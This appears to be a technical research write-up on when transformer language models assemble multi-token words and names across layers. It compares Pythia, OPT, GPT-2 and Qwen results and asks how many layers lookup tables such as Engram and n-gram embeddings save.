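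The Pythia comparisons are the most informative because the number of layers first falls and then doubles. From 410M to 1B, the model gets wider and shallower, so the capacity and stretching explanations both predict that words and names are assembled at an earlier layer. From 1B to 6.9B, the stretching explanation predicts a layer twice as deep. In both comparisons, the layer at which the model assembles words and names stayed the same.

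OPT follows the stretching prediction even though its width also doubles. If the extra width helped, it helped too little to offset the effect of the added layers.

Each account could be right about different models. Pythia uses RoPE, while OPT and GPT-2 use learned absolute positions and need more layers for the attention read. A process that already takes many layers may be easier to spread over even more. But the two GPT-2 models don't fit this idea well, since both take until Layer 7 to assemble two-token words.

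### How deeper models use their layers

The best-known evidence for stretching comes from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which found that linear maps between two models work best for layers at the same relative depth. The researchers used two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers, and trained a map for every pair of layers, one from each model.

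This pattern is weak evidence about the first few layers. If the smaller model assembles a word in its fourth layer, stretching predicts that the larger model does so at about its seventh layer rather than its fourth. A three-layer difference in one corner of a 28-by-48 grid could easily go unnoticed in the overall pattern. The maps also cover all kinds of tokens, most of which don't complete a split word.

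Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, studied more sizes of Qwen 2.5. They computed the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and the stream itself. A negative value suggests that the layer is removing information, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening what is already there. They defined effective depth as the layer where the average similarity changes from negative to positive. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

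| Parameters | Layers | Effective depth | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 | 61% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 17 | 64% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 27 | 58% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 43 | 69% |

The first two models have the same number of layers, but the second is wider and has 28 attention heads instead of 12. Their effective depths differ by only one layer, so the change seems to depend on the number of layers and hardly at all on width. Stretching predicts this, but the change happens in the middle of the network, long after most models have assembled their words. Hu and colleagues also warn that their measures are somewhat unstable. A measure based on the logit lens gives one 1.5-billion-parameter model an effective depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on school mathematics and 24 on competition mathematics.

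Early and middle layers may well change differently as models get deeper. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* measured how far each layer of the Pythia models turns a token's vector. In every model, the first and last layers turned it by a large angle, close to a right angle in Pythia-410M. The average angle in the layers between them was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. The researchers suggest that the first and last layers do jobs that don't depend on depth, while the middle layers make finer adjustments when there are more of them.

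That would combine a floor at the edges with stretching in between. But Pythia's 80% depth for two-token words is its fourth layer, which is in the middle group. If all the changes in that group shrank equally, assembly should take more layers in the deeper Pythia models, and it doesn't. The angle measures the total change to a vector, so the part of that change that assembles words could stay the same size while the rest shrinks.

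Other late processes also seem to occur at later layers in deeper networks, but results for one process are a poor guide to another. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, *LayerTracer* (2026) found that task-specific content always emerges in the second half of the layers. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which probed models for information about who did what to whom, found no consistent pattern. The probes worked best at 17%, 33% and 42% of depth in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, or at about the first, fourth and tenth layers. In GPT-2, the percentage fell from 92% in the small model to 71% in the medium one.

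The number of layers a process takes can also depend on the task and on training. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that models use more layers to combine information across tokens when they have to follow a longer chain of relations. After GPT-2 and Pythia models were fine-tuned on this task in a way that preserved their general language ability, they began to combine the information in earlier layers. If the same is true of word assembly, two models of equal size could assemble words at different layers because one was trained more on split words.

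### Looking words up in a table

We can also estimate how many layers assembly takes by giving a model the result and seeing how many layers this saves. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a component for this called Engram, built at DeepSeek. At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens, and separately the last three, in a large table of vectors learned during training. A common name can therefore have its own entry even if the tokenizer splits it.

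There are too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so a hash function assigns them to rows, and some sequences share one. Engram looks up each sequence in eight separate tables, so two sequences are unlikely to share a row in all of them. It also treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token.

The retrieved vector e may not suit the context, so a gate controls how much of it enters the residual stream. Let h be the current vector, k a linear transformation of e, and d the length of both. After normalizing h and k, the model computes

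α = σ(h · k / √d)

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model then adds α times another linear transformation of e, refined by a short convolution that mixes in nearby positions. In the examples shown, the gate opens at the end of names and phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

Engram doesn't completely replace assembly. At the end of a four-token word such as "northeastern", a three-token lookup would miss the first token, so attention would still have to supply it.

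A simpler method adds the table's vectors at the input, before any layer. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, which for sequences of up to three tokens is

eᵢ = ⅓ [E₁(tᵢ) + E₂(tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ) + E₃(tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ)]

Here E₁ is the ordinary token table, and E₂ and E₃ are tables for token pairs and triples. The vector at the second token of a two-token word contains information about the whole word from the start. This version has no gate, so it can't use the wider context.

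### How many layers does the table save?

Cheng and colleagues compared two 30-layer models trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP is made up of many smaller networks and each token passes through only a few. Each model has 26.7 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion per token. In one model, 5.7 billion of the parameters are in Engram tables, which supply vectors at layers 2 and 15, counting from one.

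The researchers then recorded the vectors at the last tokens of names and compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is high when two layers agree on which names are similar to one another. For each layer j of the Engram model, they took the five most similar layers of the ordinary model and averaged their numbers, weighted by similarity S:

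aⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢⱼ i / Σᵢ Sᵢⱼ

Layer 5 of the Engram model matched about layer 12 of the ordinary model. The simplest reading is that the ordinary model uses about seven layers, or 23% of the network, to assemble names, and the table saves those layers.

Seven layers is probably too high an estimate for assembly, because the table also supplies facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in the trained model, scores on factual questions fell to 29–44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93%. If the model had depended on the table to assemble words, reading comprehension should have fallen much more. The seven layers therefore probably include much of the recall that follows assembly.

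An example that Cheng and colleagues take from earlier Patchscopes research shows how assembling a name can overlap with recalling facts about the person. At the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", layers 1 and 2 described Wales as a country. Layer 4 gave a royal title, and Diana did not appear until layer 6. To get from the title to the person, the model had to use "Diana" from the start of the name, but its description also included her marriage and humanitarian work.

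The averaging may also add a little to the estimate. Even if a model were compared with itself, the five layers closest to layer 1 would probably be layers 1 to 5, which average 3. This effect should be small by layer 5 and can't explain a shift of seven layers, but it makes the exact figure less certain.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a single Engram module at each layer in turn of a 12-layer model with 3 billion parameters. It worked best at layer 2, where it reduced the loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and helped less at deeper layers. They explain that layer 1 is too early because the gate needs some context, while by later layers the model has already done part of the work itself. In Llama-2-7B, the second layer is also where most of the assembly of two-token words starts. But useful information generally helps more when more layers remain to process it, so the decline after layer 2 doesn't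 show when an ordinary model finishes assembling words.

A similar module saved fewer layers in a smaller model. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaced the token sequences with sequences of symbols that the model learns from its own vectors. In a 24-layer model with 2 billion parameters and this module, the middle layers matched layers two or three places deeper in the same model without it. A 23-layer version with the module also scored slightly higher on average than the 24-layer model without it, 52.1% against 51.5%.

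These two studies do not show that larger models spend more layers on assembly. Their lookup methods differ, and the seven-layer shift is for one early layer at the ends of names, while Zheng and colleagues report a shift over several middle layers.

### Does a table help larger models less?

*Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) provides a better comparison across sizes. Kocur added tables for pairs and triples of tokens to five models with 16 to 349 million parameters, trained on Polish texts printed before 1918. Each model's tables and their supporting parts had about as many parameters as the model itself. Kocur then estimated how much larger a model without tables would have to be to predict text equally well.

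This size ratio, M, can be converted into layers. Width in these models is always 48 times the number of layers L, so the parameter count without the token table grows as L³. The benefit of the tables is then equivalent to adding about

L (M^(1/3) − 1)

layers, along with the matching increase in width.

| Model | Layers | Size ratio without token table | Equivalent extra layers |
|---|---|---|---|
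| 16M | 8 | 1.38 | 0.9 |
| 47M | 12 | 1.31 | 1.1 |
| 107M | 16 | 1.21 | 1.0 |
| 204M | 20 | 1.19 | 1.2 |
| 349M | 24 | 1.16 | 1.2 |

The tables provide a benefit of about one layer at every model size, as the floor account predicts if they mainly replace a fixed amount of early work. The stretching account predicts that the benefit should grow with depth, to about 2.7 layers in the largest model. The larger models also saw fewer training tokens per parameter, but Kocur found that the ratio still fell with size when tokens per parameter were held roughly equal.

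The conversion is rough, since the ratios are uncertain by a few hundredths and the equivalent model is wider as well as deeper. Predictions can also improve without the model assembling words. *The COUNT* (2026), for example, describes a table built from counts of which token follows a given sequence, which can improve predictions without providing information about what a word means.

DeepSeek (2026) used Engram lookup tables in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 196 billion parameters in the tables and 552 billion elsewhere. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the tables feed into layers 2 and 15, as in the 26.7-billion-parameter model, although the larger model has 40 layers instead of 30. This is only weak evidence that the layer number stays fixed as models grow, because engineers also choose the layers to leave time for fetching the vectors from memory.

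Not every model benefits from a table of vectors for pairs and triples of tokens. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, reports that they learned to make almost no use of theirs. Their first two layers contain convolutions that already combine up to four neighbouring tokens before the table's vectors are added. In one model, the gate at the first insertion point averaged only 0.0004 on the first of two passes through the layers, and removing the table barely hurt performance. The report also attributes this to noise in the retrieved vectors, so the convolutions may not be the only reason. But if they are part of the reason, a model of any size that combines neighbouring tokens with little computation in its first layers has little to gain from a table.
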